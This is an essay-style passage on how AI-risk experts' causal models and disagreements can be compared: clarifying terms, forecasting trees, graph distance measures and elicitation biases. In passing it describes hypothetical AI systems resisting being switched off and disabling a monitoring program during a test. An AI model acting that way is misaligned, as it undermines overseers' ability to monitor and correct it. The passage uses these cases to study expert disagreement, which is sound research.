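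For questions such as "What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?", Chalmers suggests replacing the term with numbered versions, one for each side's definition. AGI₁ might be a system that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and AGI₂ a system that can do every job a person can, including plumbing. An expert who expects AGI by 2030 and another who expects it in 2045 may then find that they both expect AGI₁ by 2030 and AGI₂ in 2045. If they also agree about how dangerous each would be, their only disagreement was about what "AGI" means. They may still need to agree on a definition if, say, a law requires companies to stop before building "AGI", because the definition then determines which companies have to stop.

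"Existential catastrophe" is a harder term. Some of the confusion is verbal, as with the two experts who agreed about everything, except that one used "catastrophe" for loss of control and the other used it for extinction. But suppose two experts both expect AI systems to replace humanity peacefully and build a flourishing civilisation of their own, and only one calls this an existential catastrophe. If we ban the term, they still disagree about whether the outcome would be bad. If we also ban "bad", "worse" and "ought", they can no longer state their disagreement, though they clearly still have one. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, meaning a substantive dispute about a concept so basic that no simpler words can clarify it. He thinks such disputes are rare, and his main examples concern what is morally right, what is conscious and what exists.

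The two experts disagree about values, but their causal models are the same because they would give the same answer to every question about what will happen or what an intervention would change. Their probabilities of "existential catastrophe" could still differ greatly.

### Could a clairvoyant tell?

Decision analysts use a simple check, called the clarity test in Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988), to see whether a node is clear enough to put a number on. The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every event and measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgment. A node passes if the clairvoyant could say whether the event it describes happened without asking what we meant.

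"Oversight fails", from the four-node model, does not pass the clairvoyant test. The clairvoyant would need to know whose oversight, by what date, and whether one missed warning counts. "Better at scientific research than the best human scientists" is more precise, but it is unclear whether it covers a system that outdoes every mathematician but can't run a laboratory experiment. "AI causes human extinction by 2100" nearly passes, though the clairvoyant might ask whether AI is the cause if terrorists use a chatbot to help design a virus. "Existential catastrophe" cannot pass as long as it depends on whether an outcome is bad, because deciding what is bad takes judgment.

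Decision analysts also imagine a wizard who can change the future, given a well-defined request, which is useful for checking interventions. Total cholesterol passes the clarity test because the clairvoyant only has to read off a number. But a request to raise it is ambiguous, because the wizard needs to know which of its two types to raise. A node in a causal graph should pass both tests. A broad node such as "openness" would fail the wizard test even if somebody devised a precise index of it.

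Making an outcome more precise can make it less relevant. An analyst could replace "humans lose control of their future" with "AI systems draft more than half of all national laws", which a clairvoyant could check, but few people would think it captured what they were afraid of. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* lists this trade-off between rigour and relevance first among ten challenges for forecasters. A narrow outcome can also make experts look further apart than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups came much closer together when the institute asked about a broader outcome over a longer time horizon.

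### Different beliefs and different representations

Psychologists usually measure disagreement as the distance between two people's beliefs about one statement. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) calls this divergence and distinguishes it from misalignment, a difference in how two people represent the subject. Galileo and Pope Urban VIII diverged about whether the sun is the centre of the universe. But early sun-centred models predicted very similar planetary positions to earth-centred ones, so anyone comparing only the two men's astronomical forecasts would have concluded that they agreed.

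Divergence is easy to calculate. If one person gives a statement a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, they diverge by 0.6. To measure misalignment, researchers usually ask each person how similar pairs of items are, and correlate the two sets of ratings. A high correlation means the two people organise the subject in much the same way.

We can try this on the three events in the takeover example. Expert A, who cares about who ends up in charge, might rate the similarity of a seizure by AI and a gradual handover at 8 out of 10, the two seizures at 2, and a seizure by people and a gradual handover at 1. Expert B, who cares about force, might give the same pairs 2, 8 and 1. The correlation between their ratings is about −0.26, so the two experts are badly misaligned, even if they give every event the same probability. A real study would need many more than three items. The pile sorting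 that the MTAIR team tried on itself is a rougher version of this method, since putting two cards in one pile amounts to rating them as similar.

Oktar and colleagues count causal beliefs as part of a representation, so two experts with identical nodes but different arrows or probability tables could also be misaligned in this sense. Such differences explain how the same evidence can push people's beliefs further apart. Suppose two experts both think there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is safe, and its developer then announces that it is. One expert thinks developers make such announcements about 80% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, and so raises their estimate to 67%. The other thinks developers are most eager to reassure the public when they have something to hide, so they reverse the two figures and lower their estimate to 33%. More announcements would widen the gap. These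 experts have the same concepts, so they should discuss how developers behave.

Researchers can only measure part of a representation. Oktar and colleagues describe two people who both believe that scientific research is responsible for vaccines, but who disagree about compulsory vaccination because only one of them trusts academic research. They would look aligned to a researcher who asked only about the belief they share. Similarly, two AI experts' similarity ratings can correlate highly even if their models differ, though a low correlation is good evidence that they think in different terms.

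Experts' sense of how much they disagree is not a reliable substitute for measuring the disagreement. For an experiment in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 American adults to rate how true three statements about science, religion, politics or morality were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then saw the ratings of twelve fictional people and reported how much they disagreed with each person.

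The size of the gap mattered, but it wasn't enough to predict the answers. Including how far the participant's own view was from the midpoint improved predictions considerably, because people with extreme views tended to react more strongly to the same gap. Including whether the other person held a more extreme view on the participant's side helped a little more. An expert who is almost certain of catastrophe may therefore feel a stronger disagreement with a colleague than an undecided expert would across the same gap.

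Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo suggest that people may treat an extreme view as a sign of wider differences on related issues. If so, the feeling of disagreement would be a rough guide to misalignment, but this is a conjecture because the experiment did not measure misalignment.

### Forecasting on each other's trees

In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), the forecaster Molly Hickman describes a practical method she developed with Rajashree Agrawal for dealing with different concepts. An expert starts with a probability for the final outcome and names an event that would change it. The expert estimates how likely that event is and how likely the outcome would be with and without it, then repeats the process for the event's causes, producing a tree of questions. In Hickman's example, considering one such event moves an expert's estimate from 10% to 13%.

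Two people's trees may differ because they build their picture of the world from different basic concepts, which Hickman calls "primitives". In her example, Arjun has a single concept of institutional competence, while Bernice thinks separately about how well the government would handle crisis A and crisis B. Bernice therefore needs a question about each crisis, but for Arjun the two questions are nearly redundant. Hickman proposes that each of them make forecasts on the other's tree and that they start their discussion from the results.

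Some invented numbers show what this could reveal. Let crisis A be a cyberattack and crisis B a disease outbreak, both involving AI.

| | Arjun | Bernice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government handles the cyberattack well | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it handles the outbreak well | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it handles one well and the other badly | 0% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it handles both well | 2% | 2% |
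| Risk if it handles only one well | no figure | 10% |
| Risk if it handles both badly | 18% | 18% |
| Total risk | 10% | 10% |

Arjun and Bernice give the same total and the same chance of success in each crisis. But Arjun thinks the two crises will turn out the same way, while Bernice thinks their outcomes are independent. This is a real disagreement about something they could observe, and Arjun's use of a single concept hid it. To reveal it, we can have Arjun use Bernice's tree and ask both experts how likely the government is to handle the outbreak well if it has handled the cyberattack well. Arjun answers 100% and Bernice answers 50%.

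Scoring the questions one at a time would miss this. Hickman measures a question's importance by how strongly its answer and the final outcome depend on each other. Learning how the cyberattack went would move Arjun's estimate of the risk from 10% to either 2% or 18%, and Bernice's only to 6% or 14%. Learning how the outbreak went would have the same effects. Both questions therefore score higher for Arjun, although he would learn nothing more about the risk from the second once he knew the answer to the first. The interviewer has to ask how the second answer would change each expert's estimate if they already knew the first.

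Fitting Bernice's views to Arjun's tree works much less well. She has to estimate the chance that institutions are competent, although she doesn't think competence is one thing. If she takes it to mean that the government handles both crises well, she will put that chance at 25%, and the risk at 2% with competent institutions and about 13% without. Arjun's figures are 50%, 2% and 18%. Bernice therefore looks more pessimistic than Arjun about institutions and less worried about what happens if they are incompetent. But she agrees with him about each crisis and about the danger if both go badly. If she had taken "competent" to mean handling at least one crisis well, she would have said 75% and looked more optimistic than Arjun about institutions.

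Borrowing a tree can therefore reveal a disagreement or impose a concept, depending on what is on it. Arjun could answer Bernice's questions because they were about events that a clairvoyant could check, once somebody had defined "well", but Bernice had to guess what Arjun meant before she could answer his. An interviewer could reduce the problem by asking Arjun which observable events would show that institutions were competent, and by letting Bernice refuse a node. Because a refusal is informative, the interviewer should record it and the reason for it, rather than just leave a blank as in the table of the Carlsmith reviewers' probabilities.

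There is little evidence yet on how well exchanging trees works with experts who think in different terms. Hickman and Agrawal tested part of the method at a forecasting event in 2023, where half the room wrote intermediate questions for a hard forecast and the other half judged them by forecasting. By that measure, questions from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task were more informative on average than the ones people wrote. Hickman calls the tournament very small, and it tested the quality of questions, not whether two people had found where they disagreed. On a larger scale, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three forecasters with excellent track records for *Conditional Trees*, and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change a participant's view of AI risk. Experts can find nodes in a pool like this that they would not have thought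 of.

### Ideas an expert has not met

An expert may also lack a concept because nobody has explained it to them. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. In the four-node model, it is a reason to draw an arrow from harmful aims to failed oversight, since a system with that subgoal may try to stop people from turning it off. An expert who hasn't met the idea might leave out the arrow without having rejected it. The focus function was meant to record this situation.

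*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) looked for this kind of gap. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Each then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again.

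| Idea from AI safety | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (aiming AI at what humanity would want if it were wiser) | 77% |

In the survey's detailed results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, about 16% knew a little, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the term. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.

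Respondents who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

Other results in the survey make this less convincing. Although 63% hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% barely knew the term but agreed with something close to the idea, so they have that node in their causal models and lack only its name. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also weak,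 at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Even that correlation may arise partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety.

If experts were sceptical mainly because they lacked certain ideas, supplying those ideas should change their minds. Three of the four texts warned about the dangers of powerful technology, including one on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but Field found no significant effect from any of them. This was a weak test, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and they spent less than five minutes on it. The survey's response rate was 10%, so we also can't infer how common these gaps are among AI experts generally. It is still reasonable evidence that some experts lack some nodes, so an interviewer should explain an unfamiliar idea before recording a missing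 arrow as a disagreement. This applies to concerned experts as well as sceptical ones, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning.

### When the choice of concepts is the disagreement

Two experts may still want to group events differently after they have banned the ambiguous words, made their nodes precise and explained unfamiliar ideas to each other. Chalmers advises people in this position to ask what they want to use the concept for and what would serve that purpose, instead of asking what X really is. In a causal graph, a node should group events that have similar causes and similar effects. Choosing a node therefore means claiming that the events it groups are similar in these ways, and that claim can be wrong, as it was for total cholesterol.

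Expert A, who groups a seizure of power by AI with a gradual handover, presumably expects life to be similar after either, because AI would be in charge. Expert B, who groups the AI seizure with a seizure by people, may expect the same precautions to work against both, such as strict limits on who can give orders to military systems. They can test these claims by splitting their nodes into the three events and asking how each precaution would affect each one. If A thinks that limits on military orders would stop human plotters but not an AI system, and B thinks they would stop both, they have found a real disagreement that their different concepts had hidden.

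If A and B agree on all these questions, they differ only in grouping. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) examines the usual view that people who discover their dispute is merely verbal should declare it over. A and B should do that when comparing two forecasts. The grouping may still affect what they do next, because accepted terms influence which questions people think to raise. A government that defines "takeover" as a seizure by force might never collect any evidence about gradual handovers. Chalmers treats the argument about whether Pluto is a planet as a dispute of this kind, about how we ought to use a word.

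The hardest cases are those where each side can explain everything in its own terms. Field found that his respondents' beliefs formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Suppose an AI system disables a monitoring program during a test. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will see a badly specified task, and someone who thinks of it as an agent will see a drive to avoid control. Oktar and colleagues describe a similar dispute in astronomy, where both sides took the fact that the stars look the same size all year as confirmation. One side thought the stars were always the same distance from a stationary earth, and the other thought they were too far away for the earth's movement to make a visible difference.

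The two theories predicted different cycles for Venus, so observing it could separate them. The experts watching the AI system need a similar test, and an intervention might provide one. They could rewrite the task to clearly forbid interfering with the monitoring, and agree beforehand on what each expects. If the behaviour stops and doesn't come back in more capable systems, that would favour the tool picture. If it keeps coming back in forms the new instructions didn't cover, that would favour the agent picture.

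## Comparing graphs arrow by arrow

Once two experts agree on what their nodes mean, a computer can compare their arrows. Statisticians have several distance measures for this, developed mostly to test algorithms that learn causal graphs from data. They choose a graph to serve as the truth, generate data from it, and measure how far the algorithm's graph is from the original. Nobody has the true graph for AI risk, so the distance between two experts' graphs measures only how much they differ.

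Three hypothetical experts each draw a graph using the nodes of the four-node model: a race (R), harmful aims (M), failed oversight (O) and catastrophe (X). Expert A draws R→M, R→O, M→X and O→X. Expert B leaves out R→O, believing that racing has no effect on oversight. Expert C draws all of A's arrows and adds R→X, because a race might also lead to catastrophe by another route, such as a war.

### Counting the arrows that differ

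The structural Hamming distance between two graphs is the number of arrows you would have to add, remove or reverse to turn one into the other. A and B are 1 apart, and so are A and C. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) describes this distance as the most widely used measure in research on learning graphs from data.

Researchers count reversed arrows differently. Suppose expert D agrees with A except for drawing M→R instead of R→M. Most people would count one difference. Dhanakshirur, Laumann and colleagues (2023), in *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs*, count only additions and removals, so they would count two. Scutari, Sato and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Causal Energy Prior for Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs* that statisticians who use graphs only to describe dependence compare Markov equivalence classes, not single graphs. By that method, the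 distance between A and D is 0, although they disagree about how much preventing a race would achieve.

### Counting wrong answers about interventions

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed a distance that instead counts the cause-effect pairs for which one graph would give a wrong answer about interventions if the other were true.

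Suppose an analyst has unlimited records from a world where A's graph is true, but interprets them with B's graph. For each ordered pair of nodes, the analyst goes through three steps.

1. Find the first node's parents in B's graph, meaning the nodes that point to it.
2. Estimate the first node's effect on the second by comparing cases in which those parents have the same values, then averaging over how common each combination of values is. If the second node is itself one of the parents, conclude that there is no effect, because arrows never form a loop.
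3. Check the method against A's graph. It passes if it gives the right answer for every set of probability tables that A's graph allows.

If z stands for the values of the parents, the estimate in the second step is:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Four nodes make 12 ordered pairs. R, M and X have the same parents in both graphs, so the analyst gets all nine pairs that start from them right. O has the parent R in A's graph and no parent in B's. With A's graph, the analyst would separate cases by whether there is a race. When oversight fails, the risk of catastrophe is 20% with a race and 10% without one. Races happen half the time, so forcing oversight to fail gives a risk of 15%. With B's graph, the analyst pools all the failures and gets 16.25%, which is the risk after observing a failure, not after forcing one.

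The same error makes failed oversight appear to cause races and harmful aims. B's graph therefore leads to 3 wrong answers out of 12, about the effects of O on R, M and X.

C's graph gives none. In that graph, only X has different parents, and the analyst still correctly concludes that a catastrophe doesn't affect the other three nodes.

Peters and Bühlmann's example has five variables. In the true graph, X₁ affects X₂, and both affect Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. One wrong graph adds an arrow from Y₁ to Y₂, and another reverses the arrow between X₁ and X₂. Each differs from the true graph by one arrow. The first gives no wrong answers, but the second gives 8 out of 20 because it gets every effect of X₁ and X₂ wrong. Eight is the most that one wrong arrow can cause with five variables. In a six-variable example from Scutari and colleagues, one missing arrow leads to 5 wrong answers.

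The choice of distance can also change which method looks best. In one of Peters and Bühlmann's simulations, with 40 variables and 100 data points, one algorithm ranked first by structural Hamming distance and last by structural intervention distance.

### Two experts and no known truth

The structural intervention distance depends on which graph we assume is true. For two experts we have to calculate it both ways.

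| Graph assumed true | Graph the analyst uses | Arrows that differ | Wrong answers out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (omits R→O) | 1 | 3 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |
| A | C (adds R→X) | 1 | 0 |
| C | A | 1 | 1 |
| A | D (reverses R→M) | 1 | 5 |
| D | A | 1 | 5 |

The single error in the fourth row is about the effect of catastrophe (X) on racing (R). If C is right, races and catastrophes are correlated even among cases with the same M and O, and an analyst using A's graph would mistake this correlation for an effect of X on R.

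Peters and Bühlmann prove that the distance is zero exactly when the analyst's graph contains every arrow of the true one. With unlimited data, an extra arrow does no harm because the analyst will find that it carries no effect. If the true graph had no arrows, an analyst could link all six pairs of our four nodes and the distance would still be zero.

This is reasonable for an algorithm with plenty of data, but not for an expert. When C adds an arrow from racing to catastrophe, C claims that solving both harmful aims and failed oversight would not make a race safe. A disagrees, and a distance of zero would not show this disagreement.

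When neither graph is an estimate of the other, Peters and Bühlmann suggest averaging the two directions. This gives 1.5 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 5 for A and D. The average reflects an omission that one direction alone could miss, but it doesn't show which expert left something out, so it seems better to report both numbers. Each number should be labeled with the graph that was treated as true, because Peters and Bühlmann write the true graph first and Scutari and colleagues write it second. "SID(A, B)" is therefore 3 in one paper's notation and 0 in the other's.

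Scutari and colleagues combine the two distances into one score. They divide the number of differing arrows by the number of arrows in a reference graph, divide the number of wrong answers by the number of ordered pairs, and take a weighted average of the two results. With equal weights and A's graph as the reference, B scores 0.25 and C scores 0.125. As long as the arrow count has some weight, only identical graphs score zero. They designed the score for biologists who start from a graph of known gene interactions that may be partly wrong. In their simulations, such a graph improved the results even when half its arrows were wrong. An expert's graph could also serve as a reference without anyone assuming it was true.

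The structural intervention distance is also limited to interventions on one variable at a time. To test C's extra arrow directly, we would fix both M and O and see whether changing R still changed X, which means setting three variables at once. Allowing interventions on several variables raises the number of questions for four nodes from 12 to 28. Peters and Bühlmann left such interventions for future work.

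### The analyst's errors are not the experts' disagreements

The count for A and B has a more serious problem. Suppose B thinks oversight fails 40% of the time whether or not there is a race, and otherwise uses A's numbers. We can then ask each expert what would happen under each intervention and compare their answers with the three pairs that the distance counted.

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Counted as wrong, if A is true? |
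|---|---|---|---|
| Force oversight to fail: probability of a race | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Force oversight to fail: probability of harmful aims | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Force oversight to fail: probability of catastrophe | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| Force a race: probability that oversight fails | 50% | 40% | No |
| Force a race: probability of catastrophe | 10% | 8% | No |

The experts agree about all three pairs that the distance counts. They disagree about two of the nine pairs it leaves out and agree about the other seven.

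This happens because the imaginary analyst has data that B does not. B's graph has no route from racing to oversight, so B would say that racing has no effect on oversight. The analyst would find in the records that oversight fails more often during races, and would report the right effect despite using B's graph. The structural intervention distance measures how badly a graph would mislead somebody who had good records. That would be useful if A and B were about to study the same survey of AI companies, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes.

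*Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) partly fixes this. It treats the structural intervention distance as one of a family of distances, each assuming a different way of using a graph. In one alternative, the analyst adjusts for all of a node's ancestors (everything upstream of it) instead of only its parents. In another, the analyst adjusts for the set of variables that gives the most precise estimates. In both, the analyst concludes, as B would, that the first node has no effect on the second if the graph has no route from the first to the second.

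| Graph assumed true | Graph used | Adjusting for parents | Adjusting for ancestors | Most precise set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | A | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both alternatives now count the effect of racing on oversight when A's graph is true and the analyst uses B's. The ancestor version also counts the effect of oversight on catastrophe, about which A and B agree. The version with the most precise set instead counts the effect of racing on catastrophe, so it counts exactly the two pairs that A and B dispute. This match is partly luck, because if C is right and the analyst uses A's graph, the same version counts the effects of M and O on X but misses the effect of R on X, which C's arrow is about.

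Henckel and colleagues prove that the ancestor version is zero exactly when every ordering of causes before effects that fits the analyst's graph also fits the true one. It therefore detects disputes about what comes before what, but not disputes about which effects are direct, as between A and C. Parent adjustment, by contrast, can count nearly every pair as wrong when two large graphs have the same ordering but one is a simple chain and the other links every pair.

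Henckel and colleagues also let the user choose which pairs to count. Experts arguing about catastrophe could count only effects on X, which would reduce the number of pairs from 12 to 3, or from 22,350 to 149 in a graph of 150 nodes.

### Weak arrows and hidden causes

None of these distances depends on how strong an arrow is. Suppose A thought that a race raised the probability of failed oversight from 39% to 41% instead of from 30% to 50%. A and B would disagree by only 0.2 percentage points about the risk in a race, but every distance in the tables would stay the same.

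Dhanakshirur and colleagues developed their continuous version to deal with this. For each pair of nodes, it measures how much the two graphs' predictions about an intervention differ, not just whether they differ. In their example, V₁ and V₂ both affect V₃, and V₁'s effect is ten times as strong as V₂'s. Leaving out either arrow scores 1 on both of the older distances. On the continuous one, leaving out the weak arrow scores 0.23 and the strong one 0.39.

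The order is right, but the scores are hard to interpret, since a tenfold difference in strength less than doubles the distance. The method also needs data, which a pair of graphs doesn't supply. If the experts have filled in their probability tables, we can subtract one expert's answers from the other's. For the original A and B, forcing a race gives a gap of 10 points for failed oversight and 2 for catastrophe, and the experts can understand both numbers.

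Graphs are also harder to compare when an expert suspects that something outside the graph, such as pressure from investors, drives both racing and poor oversight. Li and Kilbertus (2025), in *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents*, extend the approach to graphs that can include such hidden causes. Their method lists the formulas that each graph allows for calculating an effect from data, then measures what share of one graph's formulas are missing from the other's list. It can also average the results of comparing the graphs in both directions. Li and Kilbertus mention comparing graphs drawn by different domain experts as a possible use.

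In tests on random graphs with five observed variables, single changes that would add equally to a count of arrow differences had very different effects on this distance. Reversing an arrow, in particular, could have a large effect. Adding or removing a hidden common cause had the smallest effect on average, but occasionally a large one. Even so, the new distance had a correlation of 0.82 with the structural Hamming distance, so simply counting arrow differences was a fair guide to how far apart two of these small graphs were overall. Calculating the new distance becomes slow very quickly as graphs grow, and would be far too slow for a map as large as MTAIR's.

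With three or more experts, we might also want to group those who think alike, which is awkward if the distance can put two experts close to a third but far from each other. Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025), in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets*, show that the structural intervention distance can have this problem even after averaging the two directions. They define a distance that avoids it by counting the smallest steps, each making a model more or less restrictive, needed to turn one model into the other. For graphs like our experts', each step adds or removes one arrow, so this distance is a version of the structural Hamming distance in which a reversal counts as two.

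### Older measures for cause maps

Management researchers compared people's causal beliefs well before most of these distances existed. They asked managers what affects what, drew the answers as cause maps, and calculated how different the maps were. *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?* (Schaffernicht and Groesser, 2009) describes the standard measure, the distance ratio. Langfield-Smith and Wirth introduced it in 1992, and Markóczy and Goldberg refined it in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps* (1995).

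Researchers turn each map into a table with a row and a column for every node. A cell contains 1 if the row's node increases the column's node, −1 if it decreases it, and 0 if there is no link. They can also use larger numbers for stronger links, which the structural Hamming distance doesn't allow. They then add up the differences between the two tables and divide by the largest possible total. If all our experts' arrows are positive, A and B differ by 1 out of a possible 24, or about 4%, and so do A and C.

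The distance ratio can also handle nodes that only one person has, which the newer distances can't. Researchers choose among three rules, and the choice can decide the result. Schaffernicht and Groesser compare two textbook maps of a company that grows faster than its capacity. One has 8 nodes and the other 13, and they share 6. Applying each rule to their maps gives:

| Rule for a node that only one map has | Differences counted | Largest possible total | Distance ratio |
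|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 4 | 60 | 7% |
| Count the links that somebody drew to or from it | 22 | 212 | 10% |
| Count every link that somebody could have drawn to or from it in its own map | 156 | 212 | 74% |

Schaffernicht and Groesser report a difference of about 11% and conclude that the maps are very similar. They choose the setting for the third rule, but their table of differences includes only links that somebody drew, so their result is close to what the second rule gives. Under the third rule as they define it, the maps are very different.

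They also try a simpler measure, the share of one map's links that the other map contains. The maps share only three links, which is 27% of the smaller map's links and 18% of the larger one's, so by this measure they are not similar.

Some of these differences are probably only in how the maps are drawn. The smaller map has a node called "growing action" where the larger one has a chain running from revenue through the sales budget and hiring to the sales force. Schaffernicht and Groesser considered treating the two as equivalent but decided against it to avoid biasing the comparison. Every link in the chain therefore counts as a difference, although the chain may just describe the same belief in more detail.

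More recent work has not solved the matching problem. *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs* (2025) argues that matching nodes one to one is often infeasible because causal graphs vary so much in size and structure, so it looks for measures that use the nodes' names without requiring such a match. But names can mislead in a debate where two people can mean different events by "takeover". Markóczy and Goldberg instead standardised how researchers collect the maps, arguing that maps must be collected systematically to be compared systematically.

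### Using the distances on AI risk

None of these works compares graphs of AI risk. Their examples come mainly from simulated data, gene networks and business. Researchers still use the newer distances mostly to score algorithms. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026), for example, uses both the structural Hamming distance and the ancestor version because the choice of measure affects which algorithm looks better.

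Cottier and Shah's diagram and MTAIR's map would also be poor material for this comparison, because their arrows don't stand for causes and a missing arrow isn't necessarily a denial of a connection. The Carlsmith reviewers who gave a probability for each of the six propositions all used Carlsmith's structure, so any distance based only on arrows would be zero, however far apart their estimates were.

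For two experts with matched causal graphs, the list of differing arrows is more useful than any total. A's and B's graphs differ by one arrow, so an interviewer could ask both whether preventing a race would make oversight less likely to fail. The interviewer could ask A and C whether a race would still raise the risk of catastrophe if the systems' aims and oversight stayed the same. In a large graph, a distance restricted to effects on the outcome could help the interviewer decide which arrows to ask about first. It could still rank a trivial arrow first, and the interviewer would discover this only by asking both experts for numbers.

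## How the way a model is elicited changes it

People's answers about causes and probabilities depend on how they are asked. An interviewer comparing two experts therefore needs to know how much one expert's answers would change if only the procedure were different. If switching forms would shift an expert's estimate by 15 percentage points, a 10-point gap between two experts who filled in different forms is little evidence that they disagree.

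### Pruning a fault tree

The best-known experiment on this, first published in 1978, used a fault tree for a car that won't start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimate how many of the delays each branch of the tree caused. One group saw six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The researchers warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

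Students with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems". They put 14% there and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. Slovic and colleagues then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

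| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | missing | 10.8% | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | missing | 24.8% | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1% | missing | 2.5% | missing |
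| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
| Consistent figure for "all other problems" | | 46.8% | | 44.1% |

The result was similar for the other pruned tree, which lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches. Students put 22.7% under "all other problems", when the consistent figure was 61.1%.

The mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%. This suggests a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues describe when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. There were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a pruned tree, though they still didn't adjust fully.

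The effect may occur because missing causes don't come to mind, because people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or because they trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees* and concluded that people's failure to think of missing causes is a broad threat to estimates of this kind. Uncertainty about the branches can make it worse.

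The consistent figures come from other participants' answers, not from repair records, so they don't show which group was right about cars. A second study by Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely. Leaving a branch off a graph of AI risk could likewise lower an expert's estimate of the total risk. Cottier and Shah's diagram omits misuse of AI, so an expert who worked from it might report a lower risk than an equally worried expert whose graph included misuse.

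### Splitting an event into parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

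s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, generally increases its support. Suppose an expert's support is 1 for "an AI-caused catastrophe" and 9 for "no such catastrophe", so the expert says 10%. The interviewer then asks about "a catastrophe caused by AI systems seizing power, by people misusing AI, or by anything else involving AI". The support rises to 1.5 and the expert says 14%, although the event is the same. If the interviewer also lists ways to avoid a catastrophe, and the support for "no such catastrophe" rises from 9 to 13.5, the answer returns to 10%.

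Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list put 50% on "none of the above". Doctors with the long list put a total of 69% on the same possibilities, now split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". Their average probability for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% for doctors with the short list.

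In another test, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The outcomes covered every possibility and didn't overlap, but the average estimates of 14%, 26%, 55% and 69% added up to 164%.

One objection is that people take a question about an event as a hint that it is likely. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that the Tel Aviv physicians knew their colleagues were judging other outcomes. The researchers also asked medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half judged the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%, so being asked about an outcome did not by itself inflate its probability. The inflation appeared when people judged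 one specific possibility against several that nobody had spelled out.

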